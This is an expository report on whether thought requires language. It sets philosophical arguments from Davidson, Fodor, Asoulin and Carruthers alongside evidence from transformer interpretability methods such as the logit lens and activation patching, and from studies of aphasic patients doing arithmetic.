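# Does Thought Require Language? Evidence from People and from Large Language Models

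## What the question means, and how a language model turns computation into words

Philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists have long disputed whether thought requires language. Some philosophers hold that people think in language, or could not think without it; Donald Davidson argued that only a creature with language can have beliefs. Other philosophers hold that people think in some other form and use words to report the result. Jerry Fodor proposed that this form is a *language of thought*, an inner code that has symbols and a grammar but is distinct from any spoken language. For most of its history, the dispute was about people and animals. Large language models, computer programs that learn from text and produce it, have added a new kind of case.

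In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished sentence: "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model continued it with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the researchers found a representation of "spider" partway through the model's computation. When they replaced it with the representation of "ant", the answer changed to "6".

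Did anything that counts as thought happen between the sentence and the "8", and if so, in what medium? Someone who believes that thinking needs language can point out that "spider" is a word and that the model learned what it knows from text. Someone who disagrees can reply that the researchers swapped a pattern in a long list of numbers, and that "spider" is only the label their instrument gave that pattern. Both descriptions fit the result, so choosing between them depends on what we mean by "language" and "thought", and on what happens in the model before it produces a word.

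### Five claims about language and thought

"Thought requires language" can mean at least five things.

- *Identity.* Thinking is the use of language, mostly silent. Every thought has a wording, because the wording is the thought.
- *General necessity.* Thought is something other than language but cannot occur without it, much as a fire is not oxygen but goes out when the oxygen does.
- *Partial necessity.* Some kinds of thinking need language, perhaps exact arithmetic or reasoning about other people's beliefs, and the rest do not.
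- *Acquisition.* A mind needs language to develop certain abilities, and can afterwards exercise them without it.
- *Assistance.* Language makes some thinking quicker or more accurate, but the thinker could manage without.

The same evidence can refute one of these claims without refuting another. Suppose an adult loses all language after a stroke but can still work out why an engine will not start. Then the identity and general necessity claims are false. Partial necessity could still be true of any kind of thinking she hasn't been tested on. Her case is not evidence against the acquisition claim, because she had decades of language before the stroke.

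Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, sort proposals that thought depends on language along four dimensions. Scope is the range of thinking a proposal covers, from all thought (or all thought that could be true or false) down to certain kinds. Degree is whether that thinking is impossible without language or merely slower and less accurate. The third dimension is which linguistic features matter. Some theorists point to words and syntax, which all languages have, and others to features of particular languages, such as whether a language has a word for a given concept. Timing is whether language affects thinking only while the mind is developing or continues to affect it in maturity.

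General and partial necessity differ in scope, assistance differs from both in degree, and the acquisition claim concerns timing. Identity fits the grid less neatly because it concerns what thought is rather than what it depends on, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that all thought requires language. Each of the five claims can also vary in which features of language it is about. If the peculiarities of English shape thought, speakers of English and Mandarin should think differently in some measurable way, but they need not if only words and syntax in general matter.

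Fedorenko and colleagues observe that the strongest claims are the easiest to falsify, since one clear case of thinking without language is enough. A weaker claim can be tested only if it specifies which kinds of thinking it covers, and preferably which tasks call for them. Fedorenko and colleagues find no unequivocal evidence that any form of thinking requires words or syntax in mature brains, but they call the evidence on acquisition and assistance complex and controversial.

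### What counts as language, and what counts as thought

Fedorenko and colleagues define language as the representations and computations that let people produce and interpret "meaningfully structured word sequences". This definition covers spoken and signed natural languages but excludes many other symbolic codes. They give the example of a person who sees nine objects and can represent the quantity with the word "nine" or the numeral "9". Both are symbols, but the numeral need not be linguistic.

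Evidence that thinking uses symbols is therefore not by itself evidence that it uses language. Fodor's language of thought consists of symbols and grammar, but it counts as non-linguistic in this sense. Similarly, finding a state in a language model that corresponds to an English word would support a different conclusion from finding one that behaves like a symbol in some private code.

Fedorenko and colleagues define thought broadly, as knowledge of the world together with inference over that knowledge, including prediction. This report uses their definition. It leaves out consciousness, and *Verbalizable Representations* likewise takes no position on whether a model has subjective experience. Completing the spider sentence requires thought by this definition, because it takes the knowledge that spiders spin webs and have eight legs, and a step that joins the two facts. A model might instead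 have memorised the ending from a very similar sentence in training. The change from "8" to "6" is evidence against that, because there would be no reason for a memorised ending to change when the ant replaced the spider.

Many philosophers require more than this before they call something reasoning. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a range of accounts in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. On Paul Boghossian's, which is among the most demanding, a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. Accounts of this kind often presuppose beliefs, and on those that do, a model without beliefs cannot reason, whatever goes on inside it. For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, an inference must follow a logical rule, apply regardless of subject matter, and operate on representations structured like sentences, but the thinker need not appreciate her reasons. Under Buckner's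 own "lower bound", an animal can infer by similarity, over something like a mental map, without using logic or sentence-like representations. A model would meet this standard if general procedures, sensitive to structure, guided its steps, but not if it only replayed memorised patterns.

To leave the question open, a definition of thought has to be close to Buckner's. Boghossian's condition could settle the question for models before anyone has looked inside one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition makes a sentence-like format part of the meaning of "inference", so it partly settles by stipulation what medium inference happens in. A permissive definition like Buckner's does count a lot of things as thought. Readers who would rather keep that word for something conscious or deliberate can substitute "inference over stored knowledge" without changing the evidence about the medium.

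### How a transformer produces one token

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its *parameters*, the numbers that determine what it computes, take their values in training and then stay fixed. During training the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that whatever in fact came next becomes a little more probable. Developers repeat this over text that often runs to trillions of words. They then train the model further on example conversations and on replies that people have ranked.

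Such a system could reason even though it was trained to predict words. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that it only predicts words and so cannot reason. That argument leaves out the later training, and the objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. Predicting the word after "webs is" may well require working out which animal spins webs. Finding out whether a given model does this requires looking inside it.

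Almost all current language models use a design called the *transformer*. The spider sentence passes through it as follows.

The model's software first splits the text into *tokens*, the units a model reads and writes. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually take one token, while rarer words may take several. For example, one of Meta's Llama models needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

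Each token then becomes a *vector*, a list of numbers. The list has 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and usually several thousand in current models. At this point the vector depends on little besides the token, so "webs" starts out with the same numbers in a sentence about spiders as in one about the internet.

The vectors now go through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a position, computes an update and adds it on:

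new vector = old vector + update.

Because each layer reads the vector and adds to it instead of replacing it, we can picture a single running vector at each position in the text. Researchers call it the *residual stream*. Its value at one position and one layer is a *hidden state*. When people say they found "spider" inside a model, they mean they found it in hidden states.

A layer has two main parts. A small network called a multilayer perceptron works on each position separately, and *attention* moves information between positions. For each token, attention computes a weighted mix of the information at other positions, with more weight on what is relevant. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the position of "it" draw on the position of "class". Each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. In the spider sentence, the hidden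 states at "legs" can therefore contain nothing about webs, because "webs" comes later. The model must produce the answer from the final "is", which can receive information from everything before it.

After the last layer comes the *output layer*, also called the unembedding. It is a table of numbers, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary (GPT-2's has 50,257). To score a token, the model multiplies the final hidden state h by that token's row w, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The score is high when the hidden state points in the direction that the row marks out. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

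score(t) = w(t) · h,  and  P(t) = exp(score(t)) / Σₛ exp(score(s)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks one token. It may take the most probable, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*. Here the pick is "8".

To get another token, the software appends the "8" to the text and runs the model again on the result. Lincroft and colleagues stress that a chat window thoroughly hides this repetition. The user sees a finished block of prose, but the model ran once for every token in it.

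The loop limits what one run can pass to the next. At later positions, each layer can use hidden states from earlier positions, but only those at the matching depth. A result that emerges in the top layer at one position can reach the bottom layer at the next only through the token that the software chose. This is one reason developers train models to write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning set out as text before the answer. Each written step becomes input to the bottom layer, so the model can continue from it. According to Millière and Buckner, this lets models solve problems with many dependent steps that a single run cannot solve. They also warn that in some experiments the logical validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct.

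### Applying the output layer early

Researchers can take a hidden state from the middle of the stack instead of the last layer, apply the same table W to it, and see which tokens score highest. This is the *logit lens* (a "logit" is a score before the softmax). It shows, in effect, what the model would have written if the remaining layers had added nothing.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits the idea to a writer known as nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2 in 2020 and found that the readings moved fairly steadily toward the final answer from layer to layer. When the method works, it does so because every layer adds to the same running vector. The output layer can decode that vector at the end, so there is a fair chance that it can partly decode it at earlier layers too.

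*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Anthropic work, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer Google model with public parameters. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At the lower layers shown, the lens returned fillers such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" would be an odd word to put after "has", so it looks more like an intermediate step than an early guess at the next word. But this is only one prompt, and the lens output alone cannot show that the model used "spider" to reach "eight".

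In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for thirteen philosophy graduate students, one student typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked high in several middle layers. The final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot", so someone who read only the output would not have known about "steward". The student was unsure how to draw any general conclusion from this, and that uncertainty seems justified.

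The lens assumes that a middle layer already keeps its information in the format that the output layer expects, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies this as the lens's critical limitation. The assumption fails badly in some models. The *Tuned Lens* paper found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top reading in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Later layers may also overwrite a word that ranked first at layer 10, and information that the model relies on may never rank near the top.

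Even a better-calibrated lens could output only tokens. If a hidden state encodes a shape or a half-finished calculation, the lens will still return whichever words are closest. So the fact that a reading consists of words is no evidence that the model was working in words.

A successful reading also does not show that the model used what the researcher read. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. A sufficiently sophisticated instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. A state counts as a representation only if it carries the information and the system uses it. Researchers can test for use by changing the state and seeing what happens to the output. In an example from *PatchLens*, the lens reads the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" in a sentence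 about the Eiffel Tower, and ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. When that state is copied into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome". The exchange of "spider" for "ant" was the same general kind of test.

### The lossy-output argument

The last step of a language model looks like a *lossy* translation, one from which the original cannot be fully recovered. The hidden states behind a word contain far more information than the word does, and many different hidden states would have led to the same word, so nobody can reconstruct the computation from the text alone. If the inferring happens in that computation, then the model's words are a partial report of thinking done in another medium.

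Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured the loss in an extreme case. They gave pictures to three models that take images as well as text, and asked of each picture whether it contained a certain object, to be answered in one word. A yes or a no carries a single bit. They then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to recover other facts about the picture from the hidden states. The probes came close to perfect on nearly everything, including the colours and the number of background objects that no question had mentioned. (The position of the target object was harder.)

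The scores over the vocabulary held an intermediate amount of information. The scores for "Yes" and "No" held mostly information that could affect the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. When the probes used more of the scores, they could identify a sphere's size and material even though the question had given only its colour. Information is therefore lost gradually as fewer scores are kept, until only the winning token remains.

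That is good evidence for the loss but weaker evidence about thought, because a probe shows what can be recovered from a hidden state, not what the model did with it, and much of what the probes recovered was irrelevant to the question. A one-word answer also conveys very little, and a model that writes a page can express much more. The harder problem is that loss alone does not show a change of medium. A person who thinks in silent English also leaves some of her thoughts unsaid, but those thoughts are still in English. The argument needs evidence about whether the missing content consists of words the model never wrote or of something that is hard to put into words.

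## Davidson's argument that thought needs language, and Fodor's argument for the reverse

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes thinking as the soul talking to itself. Many people recognise this experience and may accept the identity claim, that thinking is silent speech, because of it, though the experience may be a poor guide. Pompe-Alama, in *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think*, tentatively suggests that philosophers overrate language because they are preoccupied with how their own thinking feels. McGinn, in *Thinking and Speaking*, argues that silently uttering a sentence is neither sufficient nor necessary for thinking what it means. A song lyric can run through your head without your thinking anything it says, and McGinn is sure that many animals think without words.

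Davidson would have disputed the point about animals. He defended general necessity, the view that a creature has no thoughts at all unless it has a language. By this he meant that it can express many of its thoughts and, above all, interpret the speech of others. But he too rejected the identity claim. He did not believe that thinking reduces to linguistic activity or that every thought needs a sentence to express it, and he saw no reason to say that people cannot think what they cannot put into words.

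### Davidson's premises

Speech plainly depends on thought. In Davidson's example from *Thought and Talk* (1975), a speaker who says "The candle is out" and means it must intend to say something true, and must believe that her words are true only if the candle is out. Davidson wanted to show that thought also depends on speech, and he argued for this most directly in *Rational Animals* (1982). By "thoughts" he meant propositional attitudes, which are beliefs, desires, hopes, intentions and other states whose content could be true or false.

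1. A creature that has any thoughts has beliefs, and it cannot have one belief without a network of others.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of a belief grasps that beliefs can be mistaken, so that the world may differ from how the creature takes it to be.
4. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can grasp this.
5. So a creature without language has no thoughts.

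The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Davidson put the word "argument" in quotation marks, and he admitted he did not know how to prove premise 4.

### The dog and the oak

Davidson supported the first premise with a story from Norman Malcolm, a philosopher who thought that dogs have beliefs. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't notice and stands barking up the oak. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak.

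Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? The question would have an answer for a person, who can believe one without believing the other, but it is hard to say what would settle it for the dog. Malcolm could say instead that the dog believes, *of* that tree, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson replied that the dog must still think of it in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn, and we have no idea how to find out whether a dog believes these things.

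Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), objects that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, it doesn't follow that only language can supply it. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so definite. One could add that a dog might have his own network of beliefs, about smells and things that cats climb, which divides up the world in ways that English words don't match. Our trouble putting his belief into words would then come from the limits of English. Davidson conceded that considerations about networks suggest only that there can't be *much* thought without language, so he needed the other premises.

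A more practical objection is that we predict what dogs will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and this works nearly as well as it does for people. It is also close to Davidson's own method. He held that an observer finds out what a person thinks by assuming she is rational and working out which beliefs and desires would make sense of her behaviour. As Roskies points out, he would have applied this method to a person who stayed silent, so he needs a reason for not applying it to a dog.

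Davidson replied with the example of a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knew nothing about missiles might explain its path by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed it could do so by moving as it did. This person might be justified in saying so if they had no better explanation, but they would still be wrong. Davidson granted that animals behave much more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better way to explain them. But he argued that a useful explanation can attribute far more structure than the behaviour requires.

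Couto concludes in *Can There be Thought Without Words?* (2022) that Davidson was only a sceptic about animal minds. In her example, a dog called Fido wags his tail when his owner comes home. If the owner is the President of the United States, countless sets of beliefs would fit the wagging equally well, and we can't tell which, if any, Fido has. Scepticism is easier to defend than a denial of animal thought, but it fits poorly with what Davidson wrote. In a note to "Rational Animals", he recalls giving at least ten lectures titled "Why Animals Can't Think". He calls the title tendentious, but repeats that only creatures with language can think.

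### Surprise, and the concept of a belief

Davidson argued that having beliefs requires the *concept* of a belief, because beliefs require the capacity for surprise. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. If he only stopped believing the coin was there, he would have changed his mind without being surprised. To be surprised, he has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, which requires a belief about a belief. Davidson thought that any creature with beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise.

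Davidson was willing to apply his test of surprise to an imaginary creature without language. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a superdog from another planet who has never dealt with another creature. Arthur heats a shiny metal but cannot hammer it into shape. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs. Researchers can therefore test the claim about surprise without relying on speech, and Roskies turns to laboratory evidence to do so.

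Karen Wynn let five-month-old infants watch as she put one toy behind a screen and then another. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that should not have happened. Roskies concludes that infants and monkeys can be surprised, and therefore that surprise does not require language.

Davidson's own paper contains a reply. He wrote that a creature could discriminate, learn and change its behaviour without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is true. The infant's long look shows that the scene didn't match her expectation, but not that she thinks of her expectation as having been false. Roskies answers that an infant who trusts her eyes over her mental image thereby has the distinction between belief and reality. But this test is very easy to pass. The algorithm that trains a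 language model also compares a prediction with what came next and adjusts the model towards what came next, and few people would credit the algorithm with a concept of truth.

The *false-belief test* is a stricter standard. A child watches a character put something away and leave the room. Someone else then moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. Most children don't answer correctly until they are about four. Yet a three-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely believes that it is. If having the concept of a belief requires passing this test, premise 2 is false.

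Some psychologists think that the test underestimates young children because it requires so much language and self-control. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) measured looking times instead, and reported that fifteen-month-olds expect a person to search where she falsely believes an object to be. If they are right, children have the concept of belief before they have much language, and premise 4 is doubtful. Later attempts to replicate infant findings of this kind have had mixed results, and Roskies allows that the infants may have something more primitive than a concept of belief.

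Studies of apes provide similar evidence. Low-ranking chimpanzees go for food when a dominant male cannot see it and hold back when he can, so they seem to keep track of what others know. Reviews from around 2008 found no sign that chimpanzees understood that another animal could be mistaken. But in 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported that apes look in advance towards the place where a deceived person will search, which suggests that they may understand this too.

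Roskies argues that Davidson's argument seems sound only because it uses "concept of a belief" in more than one sense. All believers may have the concept in a weak sense, but so do creatures without language. A stronger sense may require language, but three-year-olds who can talk lack the concept in that sense. Davidson could require something in between, such as recognizing that one of your own beliefs was wrong, which the infant experiments do not clearly test. He would then have to explain why a simple belief about a coin depends on that recognition. The dependence seems to run the other way, since a creature must have beliefs before it can have beliefs about them.

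### Two speakers and a shared world

Davidson supports premise 4 with an analogy to surveying. A person bolted to one spot could see in which direction things lie but could not work out how far away they are. If she can move, she can take a second sighting and *triangulate*. Davidson thought we also get the idea of an objective world from a second viewpoint, which belongs to another person responding to the same object. In his analogy, language is the baseline between the two people.

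Murphy's teaching notes, *Donald Davidson*, illustrate this with a story about two monkeys. Each screams when it sees a lion, and each learns to respond to the other's scream as it would to a lion. One evening, in poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a mistake in front of it. A lone monkey might make the same error and suffer for it, but would never be in a position to think "that was wrong".

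The story makes the idea plausible but also shows its weakness, because the monkeys notice the mistake before they have a language. Roskies makes the same objection to triangulation in general, since nothing about it seems to require speech rather than some other joint activity. She adds that a creature must regard its partner as part of the outside world before the partner can serve as a second viewpoint. Davidson argued that conversation is enough to give someone the concept of objective truth, but he supported the claim that nothing else would do only by saying that he could not think of another way.

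### Fodor's argument from learning

Davidson thought that a child comes to have beliefs by joining a community of speakers, but Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that she could not learn her first word unless she could already think.

His argument starts from what it takes to learn a word such as "chair". The child has to find out which things the word applies to. According to Fodor, she can do this only by forming a hypothesis and testing it against what she hears, and the hypothesis must have roughly this form:

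"x is a chair" is true if and only if x is G.

G must be an expression that the child already understands, and it must apply to the same things as "chair", or the hypothesis will be wrong. When she learns her first words, she has no spoken language for G to belong to, so she must have an inner medium that can already express whatever those words express. Fodor took this medium to be common to all members of the species, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* traces the idea of a mental language to medieval philosophers, above all William of Ockham, who analysed its structure in about 1323.

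The argument from learning might show that there is an inner medium, but not that it resembles a language. To argue that it does, Fodor relied on two features of thought. *Productivity* means that only memory and time limit how many different thoughts a person could have. Anyone who can think that it is raining can think that Ann believes that it is raining, and that Bob doubts that Ann believes it. *Systematicity* means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

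Fodor explained this by proposing that thoughts have parts. The thought that John loves Mary consists of symbols for John, Mary and loving in a certain arrangement, and rearranging them gives the thought that Mary loves John. The meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and on how they fit together. If each thought were a single unit, like a phrase a tourist memorised from a phrasebook, a person might easily have one thought and be incapable of the other.

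Fodor's evidence for systematicity is that people who understand a sentence also understand the one made by rearranging its parts. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* points out that this is evidence about thought only if understanding a sentence means grasping the thought it expresses. Most people would probably accept that assumption. A more serious problem is that things other than sentences also have parts we can rearrange. For example, swapping the labels of two towns on a map produces a map of a different situation. Systematicity is good evidence for some kind of reusable structure, but it doesn't establish that the structure is a grammar.

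### Regress and innate concepts

A well-known objection is that Fodor's argument leads to a regress. If a child needs an inner language to learn English, she would seem to need another language to learn the inner one, and so on forever. Fodor replied that the inner language is innate, so nobody has to learn it.

The objection can also be made about understanding. If we understand English by translating it into an inner code, we would seem to need a further code to understand the inner one. Fodor replied by comparing the brain to a computer. A computer has to translate a programmer's language into machine language, but it doesn't have to translate the machine language, because engineers built the hardware so that each instruction directly causes the right operation. The brain could likewise use its inner code without interpreting it.

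Both replies stop the regress, but the computer reply raises a problem for Fodor. If a system can use a code without translating it, perhaps a brain could come to use English in the same direct way. Fodor can rule this out only with his claim that learning a word is testing a hypothesis about its meaning.

Language models are a possible counterexample to Fodor's argument. A model's parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them little by little. No step involves a statement of what a word applies to, yet the trained model uses words very well. Fodor could answer that the model has learned how words go together but not what they mean. He also wrote later, in 1998, that learning English "isn't learning a theory about what its sentences mean" but learning to associate its sentences with thoughts. This account drops the hypotheses but keeps his main point, that the thoughts come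 first.

Many philosophers object more strongly to what the argument implies about concepts. If the inner language must already be able to express whatever a word expresses, nobody can learn a really new concept, and a Stone Age child would have had the means to think about carburettors. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have equipped people in advance with the concepts they would later need.

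Fodor's defenders can reply that only the simplest concepts are innate and that people build the rest from them. For example, a carburettor is a device that mixes air and fuel, so someone with those concepts can build the concept of a carburettor. Fodor could not make much use of this reply, because he thought that very few words have definitions that stand up to counterexamples. He later said that people are born with a disposition to acquire a concept after meeting typical examples of the thing. This is more believable than the claim that infants are born with the concept of a carburettor, but it also implies that people get concepts by some process other than testing hypotheses. If that is true of concepts, it is unclear why words should be different.

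### Grammar as an instrument of thought

Chomsky's position lies between Davidson's and Fodor's. He holds that language is primarily an instrument of thought, and that people also use it to communicate. In *Language as an instrument of thought* (2016), Asoulin distinguishes a weak reading of this claim from a strong one. On the weak reading, people use language mainly to express thoughts they already have. On the strong reading, which Asoulin defends, language also structures some thoughts, and a creature without language could not have those thoughts.

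By "language" Asoulin means the mechanism underneath all human languages, which joins two items into a unit, joins that unit to something else, and so builds a hierarchy without limit. He does not mean that people think in English or Italian, or that speakers of different languages think differently. The mechanism sends instructions about sound or gesture to the systems for speaking or signing, and instructions about meaning to systems of thought. In his account, meanings take shape independently of how anyone will pronounce them. He cites Laura-Ann Petitto's finding that healthy children acquire language in the same way whether it reaches them through speech, sign or touch. This is good evidence that sound is not essential to language, but weaker evidence that language is for thought, because people also need structured meanings to communicate.

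Asoulin accepts that animals think in impressive ways. Birds and insects can keep track of the time of day at which food appears and calculate where they are from their speed and direction. But he finds little evidence that animal thought is productive or systematic. If it is neither, Fodor's case for sentence-like thoughts may apply only to humans, while his argument from learning applies to infants who have not yet spoken.

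Asoulin borrows a thought experiment from the linguist Tanya Reinhart to show what the mechanism adds. A primate acquires all human concepts, human control of sound, and the symbols and connectives of human logic, but not the language faculty. Reinhart argues that it still could not reason as we do, because inference works on whole propositions and the primate cannot combine its concepts into propositions. But it is unclear in what sense this primate has logic. A connective such as "and" or "not" makes new propositions out of old ones and can apply again to the results, so whatever lets the primate use connectives can already build hierarchies without limit. The example does suggest that human inference needs a mechanism of that kind. Whether to call it language or, with Fodor, the language of thought is partly a choice of words. Evidence that the same mechanism serves both sentences and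 reasoning would separate the two views, and the obvious way to look for it is to study people who have lost their language through brain damage.

### Carruthers on language as a connector

Peter Carruthers made a narrower, partial necessity claim in *The cognitive functions of language* (2002). He thinks the mind contains many specialised faculties that can each work without language, such as one for the geometry of a space and another for colours and objects. But a sentence such as "it's left of the blue wall" combines information from both, and he proposed that the language faculty joins that information into a single thought.

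His main evidence came from Elizabeth Spelke's group. The experimenters hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, then turned a small child round until she was disoriented. Toddlers searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally often, as if they used the shape of the room and ignored the colour. Adults used both. Adults who had to repeat a recorded passage aloud during the task behaved like the toddlers, but those who clapped out a rhythm did not. Later experiments weakened the case. Young children did use the coloured wall in a larger room, and fish and monkeys, which have no language, also combined the two cues. Language may therefore help people combine such information, but it does not seem to be necessary.

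### Thoughts as small programs

When Nautilus asked Fedorenko in an interview what form human thoughts take, she said that we can construe much of human thought, and perhaps of animal thought, as pieces of computer code. Researchers call this the *probabilistic language of thought*. She described it as the field's best current guess, not her own hypothesis, and she thinks the word "language" in the name has added to the confusion, since these thoughts are neither words nor pictures.

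Tug-of-war, a favourite example in this research, shows what such a program might look like. Suppose Ann knows two things. Each player is strong or weak, with equal chances. The stronger player wins, and if the two are equally strong, each wins half the time. As a program:

strength(x) = strong or weak, by the toss of a coin

winner(x, y) = the stronger of x and y, or either at random if they are equal

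Ann now hears that Mary beat John. How likely is it that Mary is strong? A strong Mary would certainly beat a weak John and would beat a strong John half the time, so her chance of winning would be 3/4. Without knowing anything about either player, Mary's chance of winning is 1/2. By Bayes' rule,

P(strong | won) = P(won | strong) × P(strong) / P(won) = (3/4 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 3/4.

The program keeps the attractive features of Fodor's proposal, since it has parts and works just as well if John beat Mary. It also allows for degrees of confidence, which strict rules of logic do not. It eases the problem about innate concepts, because a learner with a modest stock of basic operations can write new programs, and a program can represent a concept that has no neat definition. The weakness is that a programmer can describe almost any orderly behaviour as a program. To offer more than a description,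 one has to claim that something in the brain corresponds to the program's separate parts, and Fedorenko's phrase "can be construed as" is weaker than that.

### What the views predict when the inner states are not sentences

Taken literally, Plato's description implies that a creature or machine that solves problems isn't thinking if its internal states are not sentences of any spoken language. Davidson's view does not imply this, because he cared about what a creature can do with language, not the format of its inner states. According to Couto, he considered the study of the brain irrelevant to understanding the mind, and he would presumably have thought the same about a model's hidden states. In "Rational Animals" he declined to decide whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they came into existence.

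Davidson would ask whether the machine interprets speakers, shares a world of objects with them and can recognise its own mistakes. A model that learned only from text has speakers to interpret, but it is much less clear that it shares a world of objects with them. If it met only some of these conditions, Davidson would have no terms to describe it. He wrote in 1999, as quoted by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, that we can describe mindless nature and we can describe thought, but "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between".

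Fodor's view predicts that any system that thinks systematically contains reusable parts and something like a grammar for combining them. A model's use of vectors is not by itself evidence against him, since a vector could carry such parts just as a computer's voltages can carry a program. The spider experiment found a reusable part, because the researchers could replace "spider" with "ant", but it did not test for grammar. A better test would look for whatever marks John as the lover and Mary as the beloved in a model's hidden states, swap the two roles, and check whether the model then answers as if Mary loved John. If a model reasoned systematically and no such structure could be found in it at any level, that would be evidence against Fodor's view.

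On Asoulin's strong reading, a system without hierarchical structure can think, but only in the ways that animals do, so it should fail at thoughts that contain other thoughts. Carruthers's claim is about human minds. If it also held for machines, a model could combine information from separate specialised parts only by writing words. The design of a transformer makes this unlikely, because every layer reads from and adds to the same residual stream before the model produces any word.

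The probabilistic view makes the more specific prediction that if a model understands the tug-of-war by running something like Ann's program, a single change to its internal estimate of John's strength should alter its answers about every match he plays, by about the amount Bayes' rule requires. If the model has only memorised typical remarks about winners and losers, the change should alter only some of those answers.

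## People who reason without language

*Aphasia*, the loss of language through brain damage, provides a nearly direct test of the identity and general necessity claims, but most people with aphasia keep some language. The evidence from a patient's reasoning therefore depends on how carefully researchers have established which language abilities the patient lost.

### Arithmetic after the loss of grammar

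Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men aged 56 to 59, known as S.A., S.O. and P.R. All three had suffered extensive damage to the left side of the brain at least three years earlier. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills.

Someone who cannot speak may still have language, so the researchers tested both understanding and production, in speech and in writing. Their most telling test used *reversible sentences*. The patient hears or reads "The man killed the lion" and chooses between a picture of a man killing a lion and a picture of a lion killing a man. Knowing the words doesn't help, because they fit both pictures. The test had as many passive sentences as active ones, so a patient who always took the first noun to be the killer would get half of them right. None of the men did better than guessing. Poor memory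 probably doesn't explain this, since each man could hold at least three items in mind and the sentences were very short. In production, S.A. could write some noun phrases and P.R. had stock fragments such as "I'm not", but none of the men could put together a new clause.

Their knowledge of words had survived much better. Each man matched at least 57 of 66 words to the right picture, when guessing would give about 16. S.O. also judged correctly whether written sentences were grammatical in 35 of 40 cases. The men therefore still had some language, but they could no longer use grammar to work out who did what to whom.

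The researchers then gave them arithmetic problems that pose a similar difficulty. The problems 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same symbols, just as the two sentences about the lion contain the same words, so a person has to use the order to get the right answer. An expression in brackets resembles a clause inside another clause. In 36 ÷ (3 × 2), a person who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6.

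| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken reversible sentences (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written reversible sentences (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtraction in either order (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in either order (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Problems with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The three men's scores for brackets were mediocre, but only seven of their 52 wrong answers were what a person would get by ignoring the brackets. The men could create structure as well as follow it. Asked repeatedly for a number bigger than the last but still below a limit, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, switched to 2.997 and 2.999, and then went back to adding digits.

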